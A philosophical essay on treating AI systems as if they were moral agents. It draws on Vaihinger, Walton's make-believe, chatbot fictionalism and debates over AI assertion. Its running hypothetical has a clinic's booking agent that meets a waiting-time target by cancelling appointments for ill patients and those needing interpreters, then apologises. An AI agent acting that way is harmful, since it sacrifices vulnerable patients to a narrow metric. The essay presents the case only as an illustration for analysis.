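# Treating AI systems as if they were moral agents

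## What a moral agent is, and what it means to treat a machine as if it were one

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can properly hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are the standard example. Infants, dogs and storms can cause harm, but nobody sensibly holds them responsible for it. Philosophers have argued since at least the early 1990s over whether a computer could ever be a moral agent. A more modest proposal is as-if treatment, in which people treat AI systems as moral agents for some purposes, such as predicting what a system will do or responding to harm it has caused, without believing that they are moral agents.

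In a hypothetical case, a clinic manages its appointments with an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. The word "agent" here does not imply moral agency. The manager tells it to shorten waiting times. Using past records, the agent identifies patients who take far longer to see than others, mostly people who have several illnesses or need an interpreter, and cancels their appointments. Average waiting time falls. When a receptionist finds the cancellations and complains to the agent, it replies, "I am sorry, I should not have done that."

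From a human clerk, that sentence would be an admission of fault. Whether it can be one here depends on what moral agency requires.

### What moral agency requires

On most accounts, a moral agent controls its acts, knows what it is doing, acts intentionally, and can respond to moral reasons. A clerk who cancels appointments at gunpoint lacks control. One who mistakes the appointments for test entries does not know what she is doing, and one who clicks the wrong button does not intend to cancel them.

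The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, writing about whether organisations can be responsible, set out three tests for responsibility, which Dai (2024) applies to AI in *Beyond Personhood*. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai grants that someone could argue a language model meets all three, since it "chooses" between texts, some better than others, and may be able to rate them. The problem is control, because a system may represent one option as morally better and still be unable to act on that judgment. The booking agent's apology fits this worry fairly well, since a system can judge the cancellations correctly afterwards whether or not such a judgment could have stopped them.

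Semler (2025) uses a more detailed list in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, where a moral agent is "a genuine source of moral action" and needs four capacities. It must be able to act, meaning that beliefs, desires or intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. It must have moral concepts (toddlers act but lack the concept of wrongness, so they are not moral agents). It must also respond to moral reasons and understand why those reasons count.

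Responding to reasons has three parts. Semler imagines a man who can walk home by a quick route, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a slower, harmless one. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick route, and be able to take the slow route because of it. He must also be someone who would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. For understanding, Semler borrows a set of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving that explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. Someone could test the booking agent for the last ability by checking whether, having apologised for the cancellations, it now pushes the same patients into the last slot of every day.

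A good answer to a moral question would be some evidence that a model is a moral agent, but weaker evidence than it seems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the human terms people use to describe AI systems, distinguishes moral agency from the ability to handle morally relevant information well. It points out that people's judgments of a model's answers are only about the answers, and do not establish that the model understands or acts for moral reasons.

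The everyday definition also fails to distinguish doing wrong from being responsible for it. Semler (2025) separates the two in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, arguing that some beings may be able to act wrongly without being fit to bear responsibility. If that is correct, it explains one way a responsibility gap can arise, in which someone seems to be responsible for a harm but no one can fairly be held responsible.

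### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

None of these conditions mentions feeling, and many philosophers think that something is therefore missing. The dispute concerns phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience: pain hurts, and there is something it is like to be in it. (Nearly everyone accepts that a moral agent needs information to be available to its reasoning and memory, which is a different and less mysterious thing.)

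Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". She thinks an agent must have felt some pleasure and pain, though not every kind, to be moved by moral reasons and care about the results of its acts. Raffaele Rodogno argues that a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. He compares such a being to a blind woman with a device that reads light frequencies, who could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but not those that depend on how colours look.

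Semler answers that the blind woman plainly does have the concept of red, and can learn that blue calms people without being calmed by it. The broader reply is that people routinely understand moral matters they have not experienced. People who have never been refugees grasp why it matters that someone is a refugee, and people can see that hurting an octopus is wrong without any idea of what an octopus feels. Véliz has the rejoinder that all these people feel something, and that this may be what makes their moral understanding possible. Semler concedes that no being without consciousness yet has moral understanding, so the claim that one could have it is partly speculative, but asks what feeling is supposed to add. If a being that worked exactly like a human but felt nothing harmed someone, explained why that was wrong, and offered compensation, Semler asks why it would not be responsible.

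Semler's reply works well against the idea that a being without feelings would lack information, because it could get that information in other ways. The reply is much weaker against theories that tie responsibility to emotion. On P. F. Strawson's theory, for example, holding people responsible means being disposed to feel resentment, gratitude and similar emotions towards them. Semler accepts that people who hold such theories may not be persuaded. Part of the disagreement over consciousness is therefore about what responsibility is.

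Both sides of this dispute can conclude that present machines are not moral agents. Semler rejects the consciousness requirement but still concludes, in the thesis, that existing systems are not moral agents, because they lack the mental states that action requires and show only minimal moral competence. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the same conclusion about language models by a different argument. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and typically draws one at random according to them. Keshet argues that this variability is not choice, that the outputs have meaning only as a map does, through the people who made and use it, and that the model does not own them as commitments. On this view, the booking agent does not commit itself to anything when it outputs "I should not have done that."

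The thesis dates from January 2025, and its finding about competence is the part newer systems are most likely to overturn. Keshet's argument does not depend on performance, so it applies equally to a more capable model of the same design. Anyone who thinks the right functional organisation is enough for genuine beliefs and intentions will reject the argument for that reason.

Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by using a less demanding definition. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are enough for moral agency. The booking agent may well meet that standard already, in which case treating it as a moral agent would involve no pretence. As-if treatment only makes sense under one of the more demanding definitions.

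### Agents and patients

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count for their own sake. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because she can be wronged but can't wrong anyone. In the thesis, Semler sets out the five ways the two groups could relate: they might not overlap, they might partly overlap, all agents might be patients but not the reverse, all patients might be agents but not the reverse, or the groups might be identical. The common view is that all moral agents are moral patients, but many patients are not agents.

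Semler sees no obvious reason why that must be so. If being a patient requires consciousness and being an agent does not, an unfeeling machine could have duties to people who had no duties to it. Someone can likewise treat a machine as if it were an agent without treating it as if it were a patient. The receptionist can criticise the booking agent as if it had done wrong without pretending that her criticism might hurt it. The apology makes this distinction easier to forget, because a human who apologises is nearly always someone whose feelings matter too.

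### Three questions about one machine

Writers often use the phrase "artificial moral agents" when discussing different questions: whether a system is a moral agent, whether engineers should build it to behave like one, and whether people should treat it as one. An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others.

Most of the philosophical literature addresses only whether an AI system is a moral agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a sufficiently complex system could have the capacities moral agency requires, and the other holds that current systems lack consciousness, understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Both camps assume that the answer depends on which properties the system has.

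Engineers can proceed without settling whether a machine is a moral agent. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose work Semler discusses, want systems that behave as if they were moral agents. They call this goal functional morality, meaning behaviour that meets moral standards regardless of what, if anything, lies behind it. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) takes the same approach to language models and asks whether their observable behaviour reliably approximates human moral action, without assuming that they understand or are conscious. Semler, however, argues that handing moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are reliable, because what ought to be a moral action then becomes mere behaviour. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason, based on what the machine is, to limit what people build it to do.

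How people should treat a machine is a separate question. Mark Coeckelbergh has proposed focusing more on how an entity appears to us and less on its capacities. Dai proposes that people stop analysing AI as an agent in ethical matters and see it instead as the outcome of political processes, in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build.

In the clinic, the answers to these questions differ. The booking agent is not a moral agent on Semler's account or Keshet's, but the clinic should still want a system that gives weight to the needs of slow patients, as a decent clerk would. As for how people should treat the agent, the receptionist may find it useful to say that it was unfair. The manager, who set the target, would be wrong to write "the agent was at fault" in the incident report and close the file. The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Semler notes that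 if an unfeeling robot were one day a moral agent, there might still be good reasons to keep it from sentencing criminals, though a lack of moral agency could no longer be one of them.

### Vaihinger's "as if"

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger made "as if" a philosophical term with *Die Philosophie des Als Ob* (*The Philosophy of "As If"*), published in 1911. Podnieks (2021), in *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s*, traces the main chapters of Vaihinger's book to texts he wrote between 1876 and 1878, starting when he was 24.

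Vaihinger's central distinction is between a fiction and a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* explains that someone who puts forward a hypothesis holds that A may be B and hopes that evidence will one day decide, while someone who uses a fiction judges that A is to be regarded as if it were B, although it is not. Evidence that A is not B refutes the hypothesis but is no objection to the fiction, because its users already knew that. They must instead explain what the fiction achieves. Vaihinger also insisted that a fiction's success proves nothing about its truth, and so disagreed with those pragmatists who thought that an idea's usefulness showed it to be true.

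His favourite example was the atom, which he took to be a point without extension and therefore unable to make up extended matter. Podnieks quotes him stating the idea both as a fiction, in which matter is treated as if it consisted of atoms, and as a hypothesis, that the behaviour of matter can be explained only if atoms exist. Physicists later established that atoms do exist, though not as extensionless points, so an idea that a careful thinker treats as a fiction can turn out to be close to the truth. The same might happen with machines. If a future system met the conditions of moral agency, treating it as a moral agent would no longer be a pretence.

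Some of Vaihinger's fictions contradict themselves, as he thought the atom did, while others only depart from the facts. Astronomers calculating orbits, for example, treat the sun and the planets as points with mass and no size, and the results are nearly right because the size they ignore hardly affects the orbit. "The booking agent is a moral agent" looks like a fiction of this second kind, false but not self-contradictory. As with the planets, we can test it by asking whether what it ignores matters for the purpose at hand. The agent's lack of remorse may matter little to someone forecasting next week's bookings, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants an apology to mean something.

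Vaihinger took his idea further than most people who use it would, and held that human freedom is also a fiction. He thought it contradicts itself and conflicts with a world of unalterable laws, but is indispensable to moral judgment and criminal law. If he was right, people only treat one another as if they were responsible, and a machine would differ from a clerk in how useful it is to treat each that way. One can accept his account of fictions without his claim about freedom, and the contrast between pretending and believing is much clearer without it.

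### Pretence, belief, deception and precaution

Two people in the clinic may say "the agent wronged those patients" in the same tone of voice and mean different things, so the words alone do not show whether a speaker means them literally. The entry on fictionalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel view about numbers, on which people ordinarily say "there are prime numbers" in a fictional spirit but sometimes mean it literally when doing philosophy.

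A receptionist may thank the agent for owning up because she sincerely believes it regrets what it did. If it has no regret, she is mistaken, and learning the facts should change her mind. A colleague who types the same thanks without believing this makes no factual mistake. He may still be wrong to do it, but only if his pretence is useless or harmful.

Deception requires one party to mislead another. Suppose the company selling the agent trains it to apologise so that angry patients will believe it feels remorse and leave the company alone. The company does not believe this itself. In as-if treatment, by contrast, the person who goes along with the pretence knows it is a pretence. The same apology may deceive a patient while the engineer who wrote the specification recognises it as a convention.

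Precaution is the easiest to confuse with pretence, because a cautious person also acts without being convinced. She thinks the system might be a moral agent and gives that chance some weight, so in Vaihinger's terms she is acting on a hypothesis. Let *p* be the probability that the system is a moral agent, *L* the loss if people deny a real moral agent the treatment it is due, and *C* the loss from giving that treatment to a mere device. Precaution favours the treatment when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *L* is fifty times *C*, any probability above about 2 per cent is enough. If *p* is zero, there is no case for precaution, but the case for as-if treatment is unchanged because it doesn't depend on *p*.

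People sometimes cross these lines. Vaihinger thought the mind naturally tends to start treating a fiction as a hypothesis, or the reverse, and he called this the law of ideational shifts. A receptionist who at first plays along with the apology may half believe it some months later.

### Where the pretence could be used

At least five practices are open to people who would treat the booking agent as a moral agent without believing that it is one:

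- **Talk.** Staff say that the agent was unfair to the sickest patients, or that it has apologised, as a convenient way to describe what happened.
- **Prediction.** The manager asks what a clerk who cared about nothing but waiting times would do next, and guesses that the agent will start refusing requests for long consultations.
- **Design.** Engineers rebuild the agent so that its bookings meet the standard they would expect of a fair-minded clerk, and so that it asks before it cancels anything.
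- **Blame.** Staff reprimand the agent, demand an explanation from it, or take away its permission to cancel, much as they would discipline a colleague.
- **Law.** A legislature makes the agent itself liable for the patients' losses, by a legal fiction, a statement that the law treats as true for a purpose although everyone knows it to be false or nobody claims that it is true.

Adopting one of these does not commit anyone to the others. If thinking of the software as a careless clerk helps a manager predict next week's bookings, that alone gives the manager no reason to reprimand it.

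## How make-believe about a machine works

A manager who thinks of the booking software as a careless clerk is pretending, but she can still be wrong about what the clerk did. If she says the clerk cancelled nobody's booking, a colleague can open the log and correct her. The American philosopher Kendall Walton explained how this is possible in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), a book about novels, paintings and children's games. Several writers on chatbots and robots have since borrowed from it.

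### Props and rules

Walton's theory starts with imagining that follows rules. When children agree that the floor is lava, each of them is supposed to imagine lava and act accordingly. Mallory (2023) explains in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that, on this theory, a claim is fictional if the players of some game are supposed to imagine it. Being fictional is not a way of being true, just as a fake Bruegel is not a kind of Bruegel. In the children's game it is fictional that the floor is lava, but the floor is still carpet.

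In an example of Walton's, two children decide that every tree stump in a wood is a bear. The stumps are props, and Walton calls the rule that connects stumps with bears a principle of generation. If there is a stump in a thicket, then in the game there is a bear there, whether or not either child has seen it. A child who says the thicket is safe is wrong about the game, and so is one who runs away from a boulder. The children invent the rule, but then have to find out what follows from it.

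An object can serve as a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. Mallory points out that an actor could stab Caesar with a banana, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, and thought people could read and enjoy it much as they would any other story. Text from a machine can likewise serve as a prop without anyone having meant anything by it. Some props also represent themselves. A child playing with a doll imagines that the doll itself is a baby, and the clinic's staff imagine that the software itself is a clerk.

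People usually care about a prop only for the sake of the story. Walton calls this content-oriented make-believe. In prop-oriented make-believe, they use the story to learn or say something about the prop. For example, someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot uses the boot to tell you where the town is.

### What the booking agent's log makes true

Suppose the clinic's staff adopt one rule, that whatever the software does, the clerk does. Entries in the log then settle what happened in the game:

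| In the log | In the game |
|---|---|
| At 2.10 a.m. the software cancels 43 appointments | The clerk cancelled 43 appointments during the night |
| It selects patients whose past consultations averaged over 25 minutes | He picked out the slow patients |
| It sends them no message beforehand | He warned nobody |
| After the receptionist complains, it outputs "I am sorry, I should not have done that" | He apologised when she challenged him |
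| A technician restarts the server at 4 a.m. | Nothing, unless the staff add a rule |

The cancellations were true in the game from 2.10 onwards, before anyone had read the log, just as the unseen stump was already a bear. The staff could treat the restart as the clerk dozing off, but their rule doesn't require it.

A small change in the rules can change the clerk's character. Suppose the patients' files included their diagnoses, which the software could open but did not use in choosing whom to cancel. If the rule is that the clerk knows everything in the files, he is callous, because he knew these people were ill and cancelled them anyway. If the rule is that he knows only what the program used, he is careless, because he never looked at the diagnoses. The log is the same under either rule, so the staff can't use it to choose between them.

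The manager wants to understand the software, so she has reason to prefer the careless clerk, whose ignorance matches the information the program left out. The callous clerk may be the better choice for someone who wants a good story. The manager also has to translate what she learns in the game back into claims about the software. "He picked out the slow patients" becomes a claim about the selection criterion, which she can check. "He apologised" becomes only the claim that the software output an apology after a complaint. If she concluded that the software regrets the cancellations, she would be mistaking a feature of the imagined clerk for a feature of the software.

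### How meaningless text can inform

Mallory uses Walton's theory to resolve a conflict about chatbots, by which he means anything that generates speech or text, from simple scripted programs to ChatGPT. People plainly learn things from chatbots. But Mallory argues that the output of present chatbots is meaningless under the leading theories of meaning, so nobody has literally said anything when a chatbot outputs a sentence. Some of these theories require the right causal chain between a speaker's words and the things they name. Others require an intention to communicate, or the ability to follow a convention that one could have broken. He thinks present chatbots meet none of these requirements.

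According to Mallory, users who find meaning in the output are treating it as a prop in a game of make-believe, so they need not be deluded. Although the text is literally meaningless, it has meaning in the game, where a fictional character has said something that the users understand.

He uses a pocket calculator to explain how such a game can yield knowledge. The calculator has no intentions and does not know what numerals are, but its user treats pressing the keys as asking a question and the marks on the display as the answer. Someone who turns the calculator upside down to spell a word is playing a different game, in which the same marks mean something else. Someone doing arithmetic can trust the answers because the machine's inputs and outputs reliably correspond to those of arithmetic. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but it gives them no knowledge. Make-believe therefore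 explains what the output means to users, but whether they should believe it depends on how the machine works.

Someone may also repeat the answer outside the game, saying "Siri says the film is on at eight." On Mallory's view this is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything. Listeners discard the pretence about Siri and keep the information about the film, and Mallory points to existing theories in the philosophy of language that describe how they could do this.

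A patient can learn from the booking agent in the same way. She can rely on the output "You have an appointment on Tuesday at ten" if the software takes the time from the calendar the doctors use. She has no similar reason to treat "I am sorry" as a report of regret, since nobody has shown that the sentence varies with anything in the machine that could properly be called regret. The apology may be better evidence of how the developers trained the system.

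### Where the character comes from

Mallory distinguishes the character from the software. Siri has remained the same character while engineers have replaced the programs behind it. This distinction doesn't explain how the machine leads users to imagine the character, or who decides what the character is like.

Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, proposes that we think of a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional overlay. Robots leave more to the imagination than a novel, which gives readers most of a character, but less than a teddy bear, whose inner life a child invents almost entirely. For example, a Roomba vacuum cleaner moves by itself and gets stuck under sofas, and its owner imagines that it is frustrated. Users can switch between the character and the object, feeling for the first while knowing that the second feels nothing, although Sweeney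 thinks separating them takes some effort once they have become intertwined in the imagination.

A model with only a machine and a character doesn't explain why people ignore some features of the machine and build on others. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2022) adds a layer between the two. It compares robots with other depictions, such as Michelangelo's *David*. The statue's three layers are the marble (the base scene), the features of the marble that represent a man (the depiction proper), and the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath (the scene depicted). Viewers know that part of the marble represents David's hand, and that pigeon droppings on the statue don't represent anything about him.

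In the booking agent, the base would be the servers and code, the depiction proper would be the text and manner of its messages, and the scene depicted would contain the clerk. The server restart is a fact about the base that represents nothing, like the pigeon droppings. Clark and Fischer raise the same problem for a robot that suddenly stops moving, where an onlooker has to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died.

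Their account also includes the people responsible for a depiction. A customer insulted by a bakery's server may blame the server but hold the bakery legally responsible. Clark and Fischer think people understand most social robots similarly, as representatives of some person or organisation. Someone can therefore pretend that the clerk cancelled the appointments while knowing that a company sold the software and a manager set its target.

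Chatbots make it harder to say who creates the character. Tom Roberts's *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026; summarised in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*) argues that conversations with AI systems are interactive fictions without an author in the traditional sense. The user helps to make the fiction and appears in it. The fiction also mixes the real with the imaginary, since a fictional character can discuss today's news.

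The booking agent has all these features. Its developers chose its tone, the model generated the words, and the receptionist prompted them by complaining. In the game, the clerk apologised to her, a real person, for cancelling real patients' appointments. If staff disagree about what he meant, they can consult the log, their rules and perhaps the developers' documentation, but these may not settle the question, and there are no author's notes or interviews to consult, as there might be for a novel.

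The software also runs when nobody is talking to it. Television viewers assume that characters go on living between episodes, and the receptionist might imagine the clerk at work while she sleeps. The log partly supports her story, because it contains entries from the middle of the night. A system that works unattended for long stretches gives its users more material for such stories than one that only answers questions, and probably makes the character easier to sustain.

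### Evidence that people are pretending

Mallory's main example is an anecdote about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which parodied a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief exposure to a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people.

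Mallory finds it implausible that the secretary really thought the program was an intelligent being, because that belief should have led to others. She should also have thought she was one of the first people ever to meet a new form of life, and perhaps have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she more likely wanted some privacy while typing about personal matters. He concedes that Weizenbaum, unlike him, was there, but he also gives everyday examples, such as customers who go along with a ticket-booking system without believing it is a person.

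This is a good argument against the idea that the secretary had a full and settled belief. It is less effective against a vague half-belief, because she might never have thought it through far enough to worry about the off switch. Mallory also accepts that some people really are deceived, including those who argue with a social media bot they think is human. His argument cannot settle how often users slip from pretence into belief, which is an empirical question.

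Clark and Fischer offer more behavioural evidence from a conversation between three Danish adults and an English-speaking robot called Smooth. When the robot said "Cheers!", one of the adults joined in the toast, answering "Cheers", raising her glass and laughing, although the robot had no arms to raise a glass. A moment later she dropped the pretence and spoke to a companion in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

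They use cases like this against the media equation, an older theory that people respond socially to machines automatically and unconsciously. In three studies, 97, 78 and 40 per cent of people returned a robot's greeting. The robots and settings differed, so these figures alone prove little. Differences between people in the same study are stronger evidence. Before people guided a robot dog called Aibo along a route, it asked them how they were. Some answered politely and asked the same question back, while one paused for two seconds and said "Go straight". About half the users of a university's robot receptionist began with a greeting, and those who did were also more likely to make small talk and less likely to be rude.

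Clark and Fischer also discuss a study in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 per cent said that a person could sell Robovie. Clark and Fischer explain the apparent conflict by saying that the name can refer to either the machine or the character. That may be right, but 38 per cent would not call Robovie either living or non-living, and some described it as something in between. A child who sincerely thinks that robots are a new kind of thing would give the same answers as one who switches between the machine and the character. The Danish toast is better evidence of pretence, because the switch is visible there.

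Sweeney relies on reports of people's strong feelings about robots. In one, a US Army colonel stopped the test of a mine-clearing robot because he couldn't bear to watch it drag itself along on its last leg. In another, the researcher Kate Darling asked workshop participants to "kill" robot dinosaurs they had been playing with, and many refused. These cases show that people have such feelings, but not that a fictional character explains them. Sweeney's model is largely a proposal about how we should think of robots, and she supports it with analogies to novels, films and toys.

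Much of Roberts's evidence concerns what users don't do. According to Neuroscience News, he notes that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it is bored or lonely between conversations. The University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* reports that he thinks people are comfortable with chatbots partly because films and books have made them used to responding to make-believe. But when the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed its erotic features in 2023, many users described the change as a bereavement. A fictionalist can reply that people also grieve when a character they love dies in a series, but then we can't learn much about whether someone is pretending from either their calm or their distress at a reset.

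### Real feelings towards an unreal clerk

It may seem odd that the receptionist is really angry with the clerk if she is only pretending that he exists. Novels raise the same puzzle, which the philosopher Colin Radford made famous in 1975 by asking how we can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina. We seem to feel genuine pity for her, and genuine pity seems to require the belief that someone is suffering, but we know that she never existed. At least one of these three claims must be false, unless, as Radford thought, our feelings about fiction are inconsistent.

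Walton rejected the first. In his best-known example, Charles watches a film in which green slime advances towards the camera. His heart pounds and he grips his chair, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or call the police. Walton concluded that Charles is not literally afraid of the slime. He has the bodily sensations of fear, which Walton called quasi-fear, and these help to make it true in the game that he is afraid.

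Other philosophers reject the second claim and say that vividly imagining something can be enough to cause an emotion. This seems the simpler solution. People can make themselves angry by imagining an insult, and the anger is real. Walton is right that emotions towards fiction lead to different actions, but a person who knows that the slime can't reach him has no reason to run, even if his fear is real.

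Either way, the physical reactions are real. Clark and Fischer describe an experiment in which 150 female students watched a five-minute scen​e from the film *Steel Magnolias* in which a mother mourns her daughter. About a fifth cried, and the rest showed bodily changes typical of sadness. Clark and Fischer argue that the students were sad for the mother, not for the actress playing her, whose performance they could admire at the same time. In another study, people who watched a video of a man punching and choking a robot dinosaur were more physiologically aroused than those who watched him stroke it, and reported more pity for the robot and more anger at the man.

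The receptionist's anger differs from these cases because only the culprit is fictional. The clinic's patients really did lose their appointments, whereas the death in *Steel Magnolias* is fictional. She may at once be angry with the clerk in the game, worried about the patients, and annoyed with the manager who set the target. An apology in the chat window could soothe her anger with the clerk, but it wouldn't help the patients and shouldn't change her opinion of the manager.

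Gratitude works in much the same way. A patient who gets an earlier appointment may feel thankful to the helpful clerk she imagines. She doesn't need to believe that the clerk wished her well, because the appointment is real and she can imagine the good will. If she wants to thank someone who can appreciate it, she has to thank a person at the clinic.

Sweeney argues that empathy for a robot is no reason to give it rights, just as distress over a character in a novel is no reason to give the character legal protection. We let novelists make characters suffer even when readers weep over it. Breaking a robot may still be objectionable, since it is a real object and most people dislike needless destruction. Sweeney's argument also applies to anger. The receptionist's feeling that the clerk has wronged the patients is no evidence that the software is a wrongdoer.

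Such feelings may still be harmful. *Steel Magnolias* is over in two hours, but a chatbot can stay charming for months and adapt to the person using it. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that treating chatbots as interactive fictions offers some insight but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns about them, including emotional dependency and exploitation. Knowing that a companion is fictional is not enough to keep someone from depending on it.

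### Seibt's case for real but partial interaction

Johanna Seibt, a philosopher who works on human-robot interaction, thinks fictionalism misdescribes what happens between people and robots. She argued in 2017 that these interactions are real, and that in them the robot simulates some of the processes a full social interaction would involve. She distinguishes five modes of simulation: approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. A process can also occur in full, so each has at least six possibilities. An interaction with three essential processes therefore has at least 6³, or 216, possible combinations.

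To apply this to the clinic, suppose for illustration that an apology consists of acknowledging what one did, feeling regret and undertaking not to do it again. The booking agent's output may match the log and so come fairly close to an acknowledgement. The agent may show only the outward signs of regret. It may come close to an undertaking if the complaint changes how it handles later bookings. Fictionalism offers a cruder description, in which the clerk apologised in the game and nobody apologised outside it.

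Seibt has a point that the interaction is real. Clark and Fischer, who cite her, accept that when a man and a robot kick a ball to each other, the ball and the kicking are real, though the character he is playing with is not. Similarly, when the agent in the clinic books a patient in for Tuesday, she has a real appointment.

A fictionalist can agree with all this. Children running away from a stump really run, and their game doesn't require the stump to pretend anything. The patient has an appointment because the clinic honours the bookings its software makes, which we can explain without a fictional clerk. The fictionalist says that the clerk is imaginary, along with his motives and his remorse.

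Seibt's classification better describes how much of an apology a machine provides, but it is less useful for describing the person who receives it. If two receptionists receive the same partly simulated apology, one may believe that the software is sorry while the other plays along, and a description of the machine's part won't distinguish them. Seibt's account conflicts with the fictionalist's only if the fictionalist claims that the whole exchange is imaginary, which Walton's theory does not require.

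### Whether chatbots are more than better calculators

Williams and Bayne (2024) make a related objection in *Chatting with Bots* about assertion, the act of stating that something is so. They think there is a serious case that chatbots based on language models can assert things. Developers can train these systems in ways that arguably give their output the function of being true. Users treat a false sentence as an error when the chatbot is answering a question, but not when it is writing a story. If someone challenges its output, a chatbot can often produce a defence or a retraction, as we expect of a person who has asserted something.

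There is also a serious case against the idea that chatbots make assertions. Assertion seems to require understanding, the capacity for beliefs and intentions, and some grasp of what the listener thinks. It may also require that others can penalise the speaker for asserting falsehoods. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that losing credibility only counts as a penalty if it is bad for the speaker, and they think it isn't bad for current chatbots. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints about its readings. The complaints change its readings but don't harm it, and it still doesn't seem to assert anything.

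Fictionalism is meant to reconcile the view that chatbots assert things with the view that they don't, by saying that they do so within the make-believe but not literally. Williams and Bayne reply that it fails as a compromise because it puts chatbots in the same class as calculators. Mallory does say that newer systems have improved only as video-game characters have since Pac-Man, by becoming more convincing but no more real. Williams and Bayne think that a language model comes closer to human speech than a calculator does, in substance as well as appearance.

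Williams and Bayne propose calling chatbots "proto-asserters", by analogy with small children. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may have only part of an adult's understanding. Language models may also have part of what assertion requires. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

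Mallory's distinction between what goes on inside a system and what its words mean gives him a partial reply. He notes that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech has no content. He could therefore accept the experiments and still deny that chatbots assert anything. But one of his reasons for calling their output meaningless was that they have nothing much like beliefs or intentions. That reason gets weaker the more the states that produce the text resemble beliefs. Mallory limits his theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and says it might not apply to future systems.

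Williams and Bayne also worry that he compares chatbots too closely with scientific models. If every scientific model is fictional in the same sense, they say, the contrast between literal and fictional assertion is no longer useful. This objection seems easier to answer. An astronomer who treats planets as points is using a fiction, but her prediction of where Mars will be next month is a literal claim that can turn out to be false.

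The best reply to the main objection is that pretence can come in degrees too. When a toddler says "zoo!", her father may answer, "You went to the zoo! Did you like the lions?" He responds as if she had given a complete report, crediting her with somewhat more than she has done. The difference shrinks as she learns to talk. Williams and Bayne think fictionalism is an unattractive account of children's speech, and it would be if it implied that the toddler has said nothing. In this more modest version, make-believe covers only the difference between what a speaker does and what the listener treats it as doing. That difference is very large for a calculator and may be much smaller for a language model.

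That would change which statements in the clinic are pretence. "I cancelled 43 appointments" may be close to a real assertion, and the receptionist can check it against the log. "I am sorry, I should not have done that" is also an acceptance of fault, and a system that tracks whether statements are true may still be unable to accept fault. The receptionist could take the first statement almost literally and the second only as part of the game, although both appeared in the same chat window.

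## Saying that a machine is responsible within a fiction

When the clinic's staff say that their imaginary clerk cancelled 43 appointments, anyone can check the claim against the log. If they add that he is responsible for what the patients lost, they are passing moral judgment on someone who doesn't exist. The philosopher Anthony Fisher thinks people should make such judgments about AI agents, as long as everyone understands that the judgments are part of a fiction. Some philosophers had already proposed treating all of morality this way.

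### Fictionalism about morality

Moral error theorists hold that there are no moral facts, so "stealing is wrong" is false in much the same way as "the woman next door is a witch". Anyone who accepts this must decide what to do with everyday moral language. Abolitionists would drop it, as most people have dropped talk of witches. Conservationists would go on believing moral claims in daily life but admit that they are false when doing philosophy. Fictionalists would keep using moral language without believing the claims it expresses.

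In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on moral and religious fictionalism, Joyce (2023) describes two ways of saying something within a fiction. A child who shouts "I'm a purple unicorn!" during a game isn't asserting it. If she says afterwards that in the game she was a unicorn, she is asserting something true, but only about the game. Philosophers call a phrase like "in the game" or "according to the story" a story operator. A moral fictionalist can likewise say "stealing is wrong" without asserting it, or assert only that stealing is wrong according to the moral fiction.

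Mark Kalderon thinks people already treat morality as a kind of fiction. Philosophers call this view hermeneutic fictionalism, because it interprets what people now say and think. In *Moral Pyrrhonism and Noncognitivism*, the first chapter of a 2005 book, he argues for it from the way people disagree. He imagines Edgar and Bernice, who are equally reasonable and share all the evidence, but differ over what it supports. If they disagree about a matter of fact, such as whether past regularities in nature will continue, Edgar has some obligation to re-examine his reasons. Kalderon thinks Edgar has no such obligation if they disagree about a basic moral question, and may stand firm. Kalderon concludes that moral conviction is not belief, because belief carries this obligation and moral conviction does not.

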